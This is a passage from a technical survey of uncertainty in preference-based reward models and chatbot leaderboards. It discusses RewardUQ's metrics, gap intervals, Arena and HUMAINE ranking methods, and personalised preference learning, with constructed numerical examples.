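| 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4) | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) | 0.40 (0.12 to 0.77) | Unconfident false |
| 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.0) | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.33) | Confident false |

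The upper bound on the probability that A is preferred to B is σ(A's upper limit − B's lower limit), and the lower bound is σ(A's lower limit − B's upper limit). The two intervals fail to overlap exactly when both bounds lie on the same side of 50%.

The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons that fall in the first case, and the confident-false rate is the share in the last. Both are 25% here, and the win rate is 50%. A good method has many confident-true predictions and few confident-false ones. The ranking score combines the two:

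RS = CT / (W + α(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + αW),

where CT and CF are the two rates, W is the win rate and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. With α = 1, it is simply CT − CF.

RewardUQ argues against both extremes of α and uses 0.2 as a balance between them. At α = 0, the score ignores accuracy, so a model that is right 100 times out of 110 can tie with one that is right 105 times. At α = 1, the score treats unconfident predictions the same whether they were right or wrong, and for a model that reports no uncertainty it equals twice the win rate minus 1.

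That choice matters, as three constructed models show. Each is right about 80 of 100 pairs.

| Model | Confident true | Unconfident true | Unconfident false | Confident false | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Cautious | 20 | 60 | 19 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Always confident | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

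The cautious model is right in 20 of its 21 confident predictions, but at α = 0.2 it scores about half as much as a model with zero-width intervals. The always-confident model would rank first from α ≈ 0.29 upwards.

The score also implicitly weights confident mistakes against confident successes, and the weight depends on accuracy. At α = 0.2 and a win rate of 60%, one confident mistake cancels 1.3 confident successes. At a win rate of 95%, it cancels 4. Someone using a reward model to filter dangerous answers would presumably want to choose the weight based on how much harm a mistake does.

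A method can get a positive ranking score even if its uncertainty is uninformative. Suppose half the pairs have a reward gap of 0.5 and half a gap of 3, the predicted probabilities are correct, and every answer gets an interval 1 wide. Only the predictions for the large gaps count as confident, and since those are usually right, the ranking score is 0.51. A baseline with the same u for every answer would show how much the four methods' varying uncertainties contribute to the score.

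### Calibration error and how to read the diagrams

The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by predicted probability. For each bin, it takes the absolute difference between the average predicted probability and the share of cases in which the event happened. It then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

The bound error works similarly, but a lower bound adds to the error only if it is above the observed frequency, and an upper bound only if it is below. In this constructed example, a model makes two kinds of prediction about 100 pairs.

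| Predicted probability of the favourite | Bounds | Pairs | Favourite won | Calibration difference | Bound violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.73 | 60 | 55% | 0.05 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The bound error is only 0.008, partly because the calculation includes every pair in both orders. For 40 pairs, the lower bound is too high when the favourite comes first. In the reverse order, the lower bound for the other answer is 0.06, which is below its 20% of wins, so the lower bound is too high in 40 of the 200 predictions.

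Counting both orders is necessary because preference datasets usually list the chosen answer first. Without the reversed pairs, the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin.

A calibration diagram plots the bins, with predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency as the height of each bar. A bin is well calibrated if the top of its bar lies on the diagonal. Every pair appears twice, so the right half of the diagram is the left half rotated about the centre and adds no information. An overconfident model produces bars that are too high on the left and too low on the right, so the pattern is flatter than the diagonal. An underconfident model produces an S-shaped curve. *RewardUQ* also shades each bar by the number of predictions in it, so readers can see how much a badly calibrated bin matters.

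In the diagrams for upper bounds, only bars above the diagonal count as errors, because an upper bound is meant to exceed the observed frequency. A diagram for lower bounds would contain the same information, because an upper bound on A's probability fixes a lower bound on B's.

Neither measure penalises excessive uncertainty. The calibration error uses the probability computed from the mean rewards, so multiplying every u by ten would leave it unchanged. The same change would usually reduce the bound error. Bounds of 0 and 1 would have a bound error of zero because they can never be violated, even though they are useless. If the predicted probabilities were perfectly calibrated, even intervals with random widths would have a bound error of zero.

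Bounds can also hold on average while being wrong for many individual pairs. Suppose 100 pairs have a lower bound of 0.6, and the true probability is 0.9 for half of them and 0.4 for the rest. The observed frequency is about 0.65, which is above the bound, so the error is zero even though the bound is wrong for 50 pairs.

The bound error penalises very narrow bounds, at least when the predictions are poor. If the intervals have no width, each bound equals the prediction and the bound error is half the calibration error. The tuning rule required a calibration error below 0.05 and a bound error below 0.01, so a model with zero-width intervals could pass only if its calibration error was below 0.02. The ranking score discourages overly wide intervals, because a method whose intervals always overlap scores zero.

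Computing the calibration error from the predictive preference probability would test both directions at once. Excess uncertainty would then appear in the diagram as underconfidence.

### What the comparison found

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. *RewardUQ* recommends neither as a general choice.

The choice of base model mattered more. The two methods that freeze the language model, the head ensemble and the Bayesian head, did much better with Skywork models than with general-purpose ones. With plain Qwen 3, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can adjust the features during training. In the appendix, Skywork models raised both the win rate and the confident-true rate. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and RewardUQ suggests that many of them would have benefited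 from a different base.

Following this advice changes what the uncertainty means. Like the earlier last-layer posteriors, the Bayesian head treats the features as certain. A Skywork model learned those features from about 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains. Using them may well give better predictions, but u then describes only the last and smallest stage of the training.

Larger models did better, with diminishing returns. RewardUQ attributes the slowdown to overconfidence in the larger models, whose confident mistakes fell more slowly than their confident successes rose. The calibration diagrams for the Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters complicate this explanation somewhat, because the smaller model tends to be slightly overconfident in its firm predictions. But it makes few of them, since most of its predictions lie near 50%.

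Calibration was similar across methods. For models of these two sizes trained on UltraFeedback, every method had a calibration error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. Across all configurations, the bound error stayed below 0.04. In the appendix, bound error rises sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which the researchers interpret as a sign that large models can overfit.

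A calibration error just under 0.1 is not especially good, since predictions can still be off by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The low errors on the bounds are weaker evidence than they look, because the bounds have extra width built in.

### Intervals for rewards and intervals for the gap

The bounds pair one answer's best case with the other's worst case, so the interval for the gap extends β(u_A + u_B) on either side of the mean. The standard deviation of the gap can be as large as u_A + u_B only if the errors in the two rewards are perfectly negatively correlated. Errors in the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are usually positively correlated, because the answers share many features.

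A constructed example with a Bayesian linear head shows how large the difference can be. The head has two weights, estimated at 1 and 2.5. Their posterior covariance is the identity matrix, so they are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Answer A has features (1, 1) and a reward of 3.5. Answers B and C both have a reward of 3.0, but B is much more similar to A than C is. The intervals in the table use β = 1.

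| Compared with A | Features | Standard deviation of reward | Bounds from separate intervals | Standard deviation of gap | Bounds from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0.8) | 1.28 | 0.10 to 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| C | (−0.17, 1.27) | 1.28 | 0.10 to 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.33 to 0.85 |

A's standard deviation is 1.41, so its interval overlaps those of B and C, and *RewardUQ* would classify both predictions as unconfident. The comparison with C really is uncertain, but the preference for A over B is well supported. A and B have the same first feature, so uncertainty about the first weight cancels, and the gap between them depends only on 0.2 times the second weight.

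The *RewardUQ* software could not distinguish these two cases. According to its code page, every model returns a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for each answer. These three numbers are the same for B and C, and they do not include the covariance needed to compute the uncertainty of the gap.

More comparisons would not solve the problem. Suppose people compare many answers that share the first feature, until the variance of the second weight falls to 0.01. The interval for the gap between A and B then gives a probability between 0.62 and 0.63, but the separate intervals still give 0.18 to 0.92, because these comparisons contain no information about the first weight.

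Real reward models show the same pattern. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and measured how much they disagreed on RewardBench. The last column below roughly estimates how many times wider the interval gets if one adds the standard deviations of the two rewards instead of using the standard deviation of the gap between them. The estimate assumes that rewards vary as much for rejected answers as for accepted ones.

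| RewardBench category | Mean variance of the accepted answer's reward | Mean variance of the gap | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 2.7 times |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 5 times |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 3.8 times |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 14 times |

The ten models' single rewards differ about as much on reasoning as on hard chat questions, and less on ordinary chat. The gaps between rewards differ most across models on ordinary chat and very little on reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues note that part of the variation in single rewards may be a constant offset between models.

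*RewardUQ* uses a centring penalty against such offsets in its ensembles and describes the penalty as crucial. But for the head ensemble, its search for the best settings turned the penalty off for three of the ten base models. Offsets between heads don't raise the bound error, because they only widen the intervals.

The Bayesian head differs from a true posterior in other ways. The factor p(1 − p) in the Laplace curvature is at most 0.25, but *RewardUQ* replaces it with 1 for every comparison to avoid recomputing the whole sum whenever the weights change. In directions that the comparisons cover well, this makes u at most half the posterior standard deviation. *RewardUQ* also sets β to 0.5 for this method, compared with 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, so in those directions the interval contains at most about 20% of the posterior probability.

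In directions that the comparisons do not cover, u may instead be too large. The printed loss for the dropout method is an average over comparisons. If the training loss here is also an average, the printed curvature formula makes the prior weaker than the one used in training by a factor equal to the number of comparisons. With 62,000 comparisons, u would be about 250 times too large in those directions. The Bayesian head's good results therefore support using it as a practical confidence score, but they do not show that its posterior is accurate.

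### Measuring the gap directly

*RewardUQ* credits the unweighted curvature to Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. The theoretical version of their algorithm keeps the weights. More importantly, Das and colleagues measure uncertainty on the difference between the two answers' features. If z_A and z_B are the feature vectors and H is the curvature, their measure is

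√((z_A − z_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z_A − z_B)),

which is the standard deviation of the gap. *RewardUQ* applies the same kind of matrix to each answer separately. Computing the uncertainty of the gap would need no extra training, either for its Bayesian head or for its ensembles.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They argue that uncertainty about single rewards is not well defined because the level of the rewards for each prompt is arbitrary, the same problem that centring addresses in ensembles. A prior does give each reward a posterior, but part of the posterior's spread never shrinks, as in the two-answer example at the start.

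Their model takes both answers as input and predicts the gap g directly. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, which gives a variance v for the gap, and the model divides g by √(1 + λv). This is the correction used earlier to turn a plug-in probability into a predictive one, with an adjustable λ in place of π/8. Unlike a model that gives each answer its own reward, a model that scores pairs can predict circular preferences.

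Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as this uncertainty rose, both on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs in which style is misleading. They then had a stronger but slower language model judge the most uncertain pairs. This improved accuracy more than sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs, and it also gave better results when they used the judgements to train a language model. Their study did not include the four methods from *RewardUQ*, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit comes from measuring the gap directly.

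### Why a good ranking may not carry over to training

*RewardUQ* omits reinforcement learning because, the researchers argue, the result of a training run depends on many things besides the uncertainty estimates. They argue that finding reliable estimates first gives a better foundation than expensive end-to-end experiments. They acknowledge that the ranking score may not capture everything that matters in later use.

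This is a reasonable way to isolate one component, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, where uncertainty matters most. RewardBench contains a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning searches for answers that the reward model overrates. A method could rank first on RewardBench and still report low uncertainty about those overrated answers. The study therefore doesn't show which method would best prevent reward hacking or save the most annotation.

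A later study, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), uses conformal prediction to set the width of its intervals from errors on held-out data. On three preference datasets, it reports ranking predictions by uncertainty more reliably than both model-based methods and other interval methods. It too focuses on offline tests and leaves broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

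Three of the *RewardUQ* researchers also worked on *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which does test a later use. The team generated answers to each prompt with 30 language models and used a head ensemble, with the same kind of bounds, to choose which two to compare. A large language model judged each pair. The team then trained a new reward model on each resulting dataset and separately fine-tuned a language model on it with DPO. The table gives the gain over the untrained starting model for four of the nine selection rules.

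| Rule for choosing the pair | Mean gain on four language-model benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Widest bounds on the preference probability | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Highest upper bound on the preference probability | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. By that standard, choosing the pair with the widest bounds was clearly worse than chance for fine-tuning and no better than chance for reward modelling.

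Their explanation is that training works best on pairs with a large difference in quality. The widest-bounds rule tends to avoid such pairs. The logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so an interval of a given width in reward covers the widest range of probabilities when the mean rewards are equal. The missing covariance may also have made the rule perform worse, because the rule can select two answers whose separate rewards are uncertain but whose difference in reward is already well known. Testing a version based on the standard deviation of that difference would show how much this matters.

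The success of the highest-upper-bound rule is not clear evidence for the uncertainty estimates either. The judge's best-and-worst rule did almost as well without using reward uncertainty, although it needed judgements of all 30 answers instead of two. Showing whether the bounds helped would require a comparison with a rule that picks the pair with the largest predicted gap and ignores u, but none of the nine rules does this.

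## Chatbot leaderboards: intervals, ranks and win probabilities

Public chatbot leaderboards use the oldest version of the Bradley-Terry model, with one strength for each chatbot. The best known, Arena, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots, and then picks the better one, calls it a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) set out the method when the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site, reported a total of over 3 million votes.

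### How Arena computes scores, intervals and ranks

The site originally used Elo scores, named after the rating system from chess. Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which they considered better for statistical estimation. Their method works as follows:

1. Fix one chatbot's strength at zero and find the strengths that best fit the votes. Each vote's weight is inversely proportional to how often its pair of chatbots came up, so the scores are those that would result if every pair met equally often.
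2. Compute a standard error for each strength with the "sandwich" formula. In large samples, this formula stays valid even if the votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.
3. Take the strength plus or minus a multiple of its standard error as the interval.
4. Give each chatbot the rank 1 plus the number of chatbots whose intervals lie entirely above its own.

Arena converts strengths to an Elo-like scale for display. The standard conversion, which *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses, multiplies strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. A lead of D points then gives a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). Arena describes its conversion as multiplying by 400, but this description probably leaves out the division by ln 10. Under the logistic formula on the same page, multiplying by 400 would give a 10-point lead a win probability of 50.6% instead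 of the usual 51.4%.

The 2024 paper also tested the bootstrap, which refits the scores to many resampled copies of the votes, but chose the sandwich formula because its intervals were narrower in large samples. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), however, the site used the bootstrap until July 2025, then switched to a direct formula that gave nearly the same intervals with far less computation. A weighting scheme introduced at the same time made the intervals wider.

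The rule in step 4 gives each chatbot the best rank it could plausibly have, so many chatbots share a rank. LMArena announced a replacement in November 2025. The leaderboard now gives each chatbot a unique "raw rank" based on its score, and a "rank spread" from its best to its worst plausible rank. The best rank follows the old rule. The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other chatbots whose intervals extend above the lower end of that chatbot's interval.

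These ranks are reliable only if all the intervals are right at once. Chiang and colleagues therefore say ranking technically requires wider, joint intervals. With 50 chatbots, the chi-squared method they describe would make each interval about four times as wide. Arena computes the rank spread from the intervals it prints beside the scores and does not mention widening them. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, instead test every pair of models and correct for the number of tests involving each model. A model's best rank is then 1 plus the number of models that score significantly higher, and its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number that score significantly lower. They say the method also works for pairwise votes such as Arena's.

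### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

Arena reports 95% confidence intervals, which means that if it could collect the votes again many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the chatbot's true score. People often read a confidence interval as if it were a 95% credible interval, which contains the score with 95% probability given the votes actually cast, the prior and the model.

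The two nearly agree when there are many votes, the prior is fairly flat over the plausible scores, and the model fits. In a constructed example, a new chatbot faces an opponent whose score is already known. The prior for its lead over the opponent is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 174 points, and the credible intervals use the Laplace approximation.

| Votes won by the new chatbot | Estimated lead (95% confidence interval) | Posterior mode of lead (95% credible interval) |
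|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 382 (23 to 741) | 216 (10 to 421) |
| 900 of 1,000 | 382 (346 to 418) | 378 (342 to 413) |

The prior nearly halves the estimated lead with 10 votes but hardly matters with 1,000, the minimum Arena (2026) requires before it lists a chatbot. A prior would matter more for results within a single language or topic, where a chatbot may have few votes. An analyst could then centre the prior on the score of the chatbot's predecessor. This might improve predictions, but a new chatbot's rank would depend partly on its maker's past results, which is hard to defend in a public competition.

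Even with many votes, a sandwich confidence interval and an ordinary posterior interval can differ. If the votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the sandwich formula adjusts the interval's width, but an ordinary posterior doesn't. Weighting can also make the posterior's width wrong. If every vote has a weight of 5 and the analyst counts each one as five separate votes, the posterior standard deviation will be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

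### Which chatbot fixes the scale

Votes determine only the differences between scores, so an interval around one score describes a lead over whatever fixes the scale. Suppose A and B have met so often that A's lead over B has a standard deviation of 3 points. Both have rarely faced C, so their average lead over C has a standard deviation of 20 points. Assume the two leads are independent.

| Scale fixed by | SD of A's score | SD of B's score | SD of C's score | SD of A's lead over B |
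|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of all three = 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 13.3 | 3 |
| B = 0 | 3 | 0 | 20.1 | 3 |

Arena computes rank spreads from the separate intervals, so the choice of reference can change the spreads too. Suppose A leads B by 10 points. Their intervals overlap widely when C is the reference, but when B is the reference, B's score is exactly 0 and A's interval runs from about 4 to 16, so A is clearly ahead. Ranks based on the standard deviation of each lead would not depend on the reference.

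Rating leads are comparable only within one leaderboard. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that readers cannot simply subtract a rating in one arena from a rating in another.

### A distribution over ranks

A program can compute ranks from posterior samples by sorting the chatbots by strength within each sample and recording their positions. The share of samples in which a chatbot comes first is the probability that it is the strongest. Counting second places or top-five finishes gives their probabilities in the same way. Sorting within samples accounts for the covariance between strengths, and the choice of reference doesn't affect the ranks because it shifts every strength in a sample equally.

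The constructed example below has two well-tested chatbots, X and Y, and a newcomer, Z, with independent normal posteriors.

| Chatbot | Mean score (standard deviation) | First | Second | Third | Arena's rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1500 (1) | 57% | 43% | 0% | 1 to 2 |
| Z | 1495 (30) | 43% | 13% | 43% | 1 to 3 |
| Y | 1490 (1) | 0% | 43% | 57% | 2 to 3 |

Z has a raw rank of 2 and an average rank of 2, yet second is its least likely position. An error bar from 1 to 3 around its rank would not show this. Someone looking for the best chatbot might test Z further, while someone trying to avoid the worst might choose X.

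The example also shows a flaw in Arena's explanation of its spreads, which describes two chatbots as tied if their spreads overlap. The spreads of X and Y overlap because either chatbot could be second, but X is almost certainly stronger than Y. X is second if Z is stronger than both, and Y is second if Z is weaker than both.

Rank distributions are less reliable when chatbots are equally strong. Neuhof and Benjamini define the rank of tied models as the whole range of places they share. In simulations with ties, bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% without ties. Posterior samples can mislead similarly, because a continuous prior assigns zero probability to an exact tie. If two chatbots are equally strong and the prior is nearly flat, the posterior would give one of them more than a 95% probability of being stronger in about one dataset in ten.

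### A Bayesian leaderboard

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a leaderboard built on a full posterior. The researchers work at Prolific, the platform used in the OPEN study, and recruited 23,404 people from the United States and United Kingdom. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots, from a set of 28, for at least three turns. They then compared the two on five criteria, including an overall winner.

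The statistical model adds a probability of a tie to Bradley-Terry. Each chatbot has a general strength plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Partial pooling pulls the adjustments for small groups towards zero unless the data support them. The researchers then weight each group by its share of the census population.

The main score on the HUMAINE leaderboard is the expected number of points a chatbot would earn from playing every other chatbot once, with half a point for a tie. This is easier to interpret than a Bradley-Terry strength, which depends on an arbitrary constant, but it varies with the rivals on the list. According to Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* page, the team computes these points for each posterior sample and also reports each chatbot's average rank, the credible interval for its rank, and the share of samples in which it comes first.

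Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the strongest chatbot. In an earlier version of the paper, with 21,352 participants and 27 chatbots, the probability was 97%. Lower in the ranking, many credible intervals overlapped, and Petrova and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the chatbots.

The 95.6% applies to the whole census-weighted population. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A young American could therefore reasonably choose a chatbot other than the probable overall winner.

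Other Bayesian analyses use less of the posterior. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model to benchmark results instead of human votes. It draws the LLMs' strengths by Metropolis sampling but then ranks them by their posterior means, so the ranking doesn't show how certain the order is.

### Being stronger and being preferred

The probability that one chatbot is stronger than another differs from the probability that a voter prefers it. Suppose the posterior for A's lead over B is normal, with a mean of 10 Elo points and a standard deviation of 8. The probability that A is stronger is then Φ(10/8) = 0.89, but the probability that a voter prefers A is only 0.514, because a 10-point lead is small.

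| Lead (standard deviation) | Probability that A is stronger | Probability that a voter prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (80) | 55% | 51% |
| 10 (8) | 89% | 51% |
| 10 (2) | Over 99.9% | 51% |
| 100 (80) | 89% | 63% |

More votes can make it almost certain that A is stronger, but voters will still choose A only slightly more than half the time. Similarly, HUMAINE's 95.6% is the probability that Gemini is the strongest model, not the share of people who prefer it.

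*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* describes the Arena convention of counting a tied vote as half a win for each side. Under that convention, the second probability, 51.4%, includes half the ties. If a third of all votes were ties, about 35% of voters would choose A and 32% would choose B.

### What the intervals omit

Arena's voters choose to take part. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, and acknowledged that this could bias the results. More votes from the same kinds of people narrow the intervals without correcting that bias. Petrova and colleagues criticise Arena on this point. HUMAINE's census weights adjust for age, ethnicity and politics, but not for other ways in which people who take paid online studies might be unusual.

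Chiang and colleagues defend the votes by reporting that site visitors agreed with expert graders 73% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. They mostly attribute the lower agreement to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors. In the same data, careless votes also seem to make leads look smaller. In a sample of 160 contests, voters gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81% against Llama-2-13B, which corresponds to a lead of 254 points. The two experts gave it win rates of 89% and 87%, which correspond to leads of 370 and 329 points.

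The intervals are also computed as if votes were independent, although one person may vote many times. The January 2024 data averaged 2.7 conversations per user. If each person voted ten times on the same two chatbots, with a correlation of 0.2 between their votes, the correct standard error would be 1.7 times the usual one. Resampling people instead of votes corrects for this. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, tried resampling by week but cautions that this is no substitute for grouping votes by user. Outsiders cannot group Arena's released votes by user because the data do not identify voters, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes. For the same reason, they could not apply the Bayesian model in *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025), which estimates each voter's reliability. Since September 2025, Arena itself has removed votes from people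 with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

Selective submission creates a different error. Developers can test several unreleased versions privately and release the one that scores best. Petrova and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* for the charge that undisclosed private testing can distort rankings. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest of the ten scores will be 17 points too high on average. Its 95% interval will contain the true score only 78% of the time. A posterior computed from that version's votes alone would have the same problem.

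Arena's 2026 policy openly allows developers to test multiple versions. Arena marks a released version's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In the example, 1,000 new votes would remove the error if Arena used only those votes, but would halve it if Arena pooled them with the old ones. Arena also gives developers conversation data from these private tests to help them improve their models. If a developer uses the data to tailor a model to Arena's voters, the rise in its Arena score is real, but neither new votes nor a wider interval would show whether the model had improved for anyone else.

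Arena also claims in its policy that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. Under an earlier version of the policy, Arena showed chatbots with high or uncertain scores more often. It now typically samples public chatbots equally, with some adjustments. Reweighting can correct for how often chatbots are paired, but not for who votes or which versions developers release.

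Finally, the votes may not fit a single scale. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the target is then the best-fitting set of Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed mix of prompts, with every pair of models weighted equally. The sandwich interval describes uncertainty about those scores, but even the best-fitting scores can be wrong for a particular pair. Chiang and colleagues found that their intervals had the right coverage in simulations, but they generated the simulated votes from the Bradley-Terry model, so the test could not reveal errors caused by votes that don't fit it.

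*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' scores predicted. If that factor multiplies the log-odds, a 100-point lead over a previous version gives a win probability of 69%, not 64%. A correction with four to six parameters roughly halved the error on held-out votes but barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the ranking can be sound even when the win probabilities between related models are wrong.

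Rankings also depend on the mix of prompts. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that they changed substantially with prompt length and topic. Arena publishes separate leaderboards for expert-level prompts and eight occupational fields, so readers can see some of this variation.

In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary one-chatbot conversations that it had converted into contests. It found that people favoured the answer on the left, and that chatbots did better if the same company's model had written the earlier replies, so it added a coefficient for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model. Arena reports that the extra votes narrow the intervals. However, the converted conversations tend to have longer and harder prompts, so scores from before and after the change do not measure quite the same thing.

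## Posteriors for one person's preferences

In the HUMAINE study, age groups ranked chatbots differently, so the overall winner may not be the best chatbot for a particular person. A model of that person's preferences could help predict which one would suit them, but one person gives few answers, which leaves much about their preferences uncertain. That uncertainty is easy to confuse with disagreement among people.

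### Two groups or one unknown person

In a constructed example, half of a population picks a detailed answer over a concise one 90% of the time, and the other half picks the concise one 90% of the time. The table gives the probability that the next choice is the detailed answer.

| Who answers next | Before any answers | After one choice of the detailed answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, from an unknown group | 50% | 82% | 89% |
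| The same person, known to be indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A new person each time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three predictions start at 50%, but only the person from an unknown group becomes easier to predict, so it is worth asking that person one question. A developer who must give everyone the same answer gains nothing from more comparisons, because the group sizes and preferences are already known.

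The size of the uncertainty also differs. If 1,000 different people answer, the share who pick the detailed answer has a standard deviation of about 0.016. The unknown person's probability of picking it is either 10% or 90%, so it has a standard deviation of 0.4. A useful report on the population would give each group's size and preference, while a report on the person would give the probability that they belong to each group.

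Researchers need more than one answer per person to distinguish opposed groups from indifferent people. A person from either opposed group gives the same answer 82% of the time when asked the same question twice, while an indifferent person does so 50% of the time.

### Variational Preference Learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use the same case of detailed and concise answers to show how a single Bradley-Terry reward model averages opposed preferences. Their method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), gives each person a hidden variable z that can change every reward:

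1. An encoder network reads a few of one person's choices and outputs a distribution over z.
2. The program draws a value of z, and a reward model scores each answer given that value.
3. Training raises the probability of the person's choices and penalises the KL divergence between the distribution over z and a shared prior.

Training VPL requires knowing which answers came from the same person, but nothing else about that person. Poddar and colleagues report that VPL predicted preferences 10% to 25% better than existing methods on two language tasks. They contrast it with an earlier method that outputs only the mean and variance of each reward across people. The variance can reveal that people disagree, but not which side a particular person is on.

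The coordinates of z, like network weights, are not interpretable on their own, so an analyst would report the spread of reward gaps across draws of z.

The spread of z can also be misleading. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can suffer posterior collapse when each person gives few answers and the reward model is very flexible. The encoder then outputs nearly the prior for everyone, which avoids the KL penalty, and the reward model gives the same rewards for every value of z. In the example above, a collapsed model would have a wide posterior for z but predict 50% for everyone, with no uncertainty about that prediction. Kim and Kim reduce the problem by inventing a second annotator for each real one, with every choice reversed, and using the pair to guide the encoder.

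### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

VPL has to learn its hidden variable from many people's data. Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), the method in *The Missing Coefficients*, needs data from only one person, but developers must list the relevant rewards in advance. For story writing there are 16, including imagery, readability and surprise. For each reward, the researchers train an expert, which is a LoRA adapter on a shared language model. BPM infers how much the person cares about each reward and averages the experts accordingly, without any further training.

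For each pair of outputs, BPM computes the difference in each reward and divides all the differences by the largest absolute difference. The resulting vector, d, keeps the direction of the differences but not their overall size. The probability that the person picks the first output is σ(w·d/τ), where w contains the person's weights and τ is the temperature.

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so BPM gives them a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over lists of this kind. Its one setting, s, is the same for every reward. With L rewards, each weight has a prior mean of 1/L and a variance of

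(L − 1) / (L²(Ls + 1)).

A large s makes nearly equal weights most probable, s = 1 makes all lists equally probable, and an s below 1 favours lists dominated by a few weights. The researchers use 0.199 for summaries of radiology reports, 0.247 for image captions and 0.991 for stories. The weight on each of the 29 summary rewards therefore has a prior mean of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.070. They fixed the rule for choosing s before the reported experiments, after a pilot in which s = 1 predicted choices less well.

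### Why the temperature needs a posterior

Because w·d always lies between −1 and 1, fixing τ at 1 would cap every predicted probability at 73%, much as the length limit does in the driving studies. BPM instead gives τ a wide prior with a median of 2 and estimates τ together with the weights.

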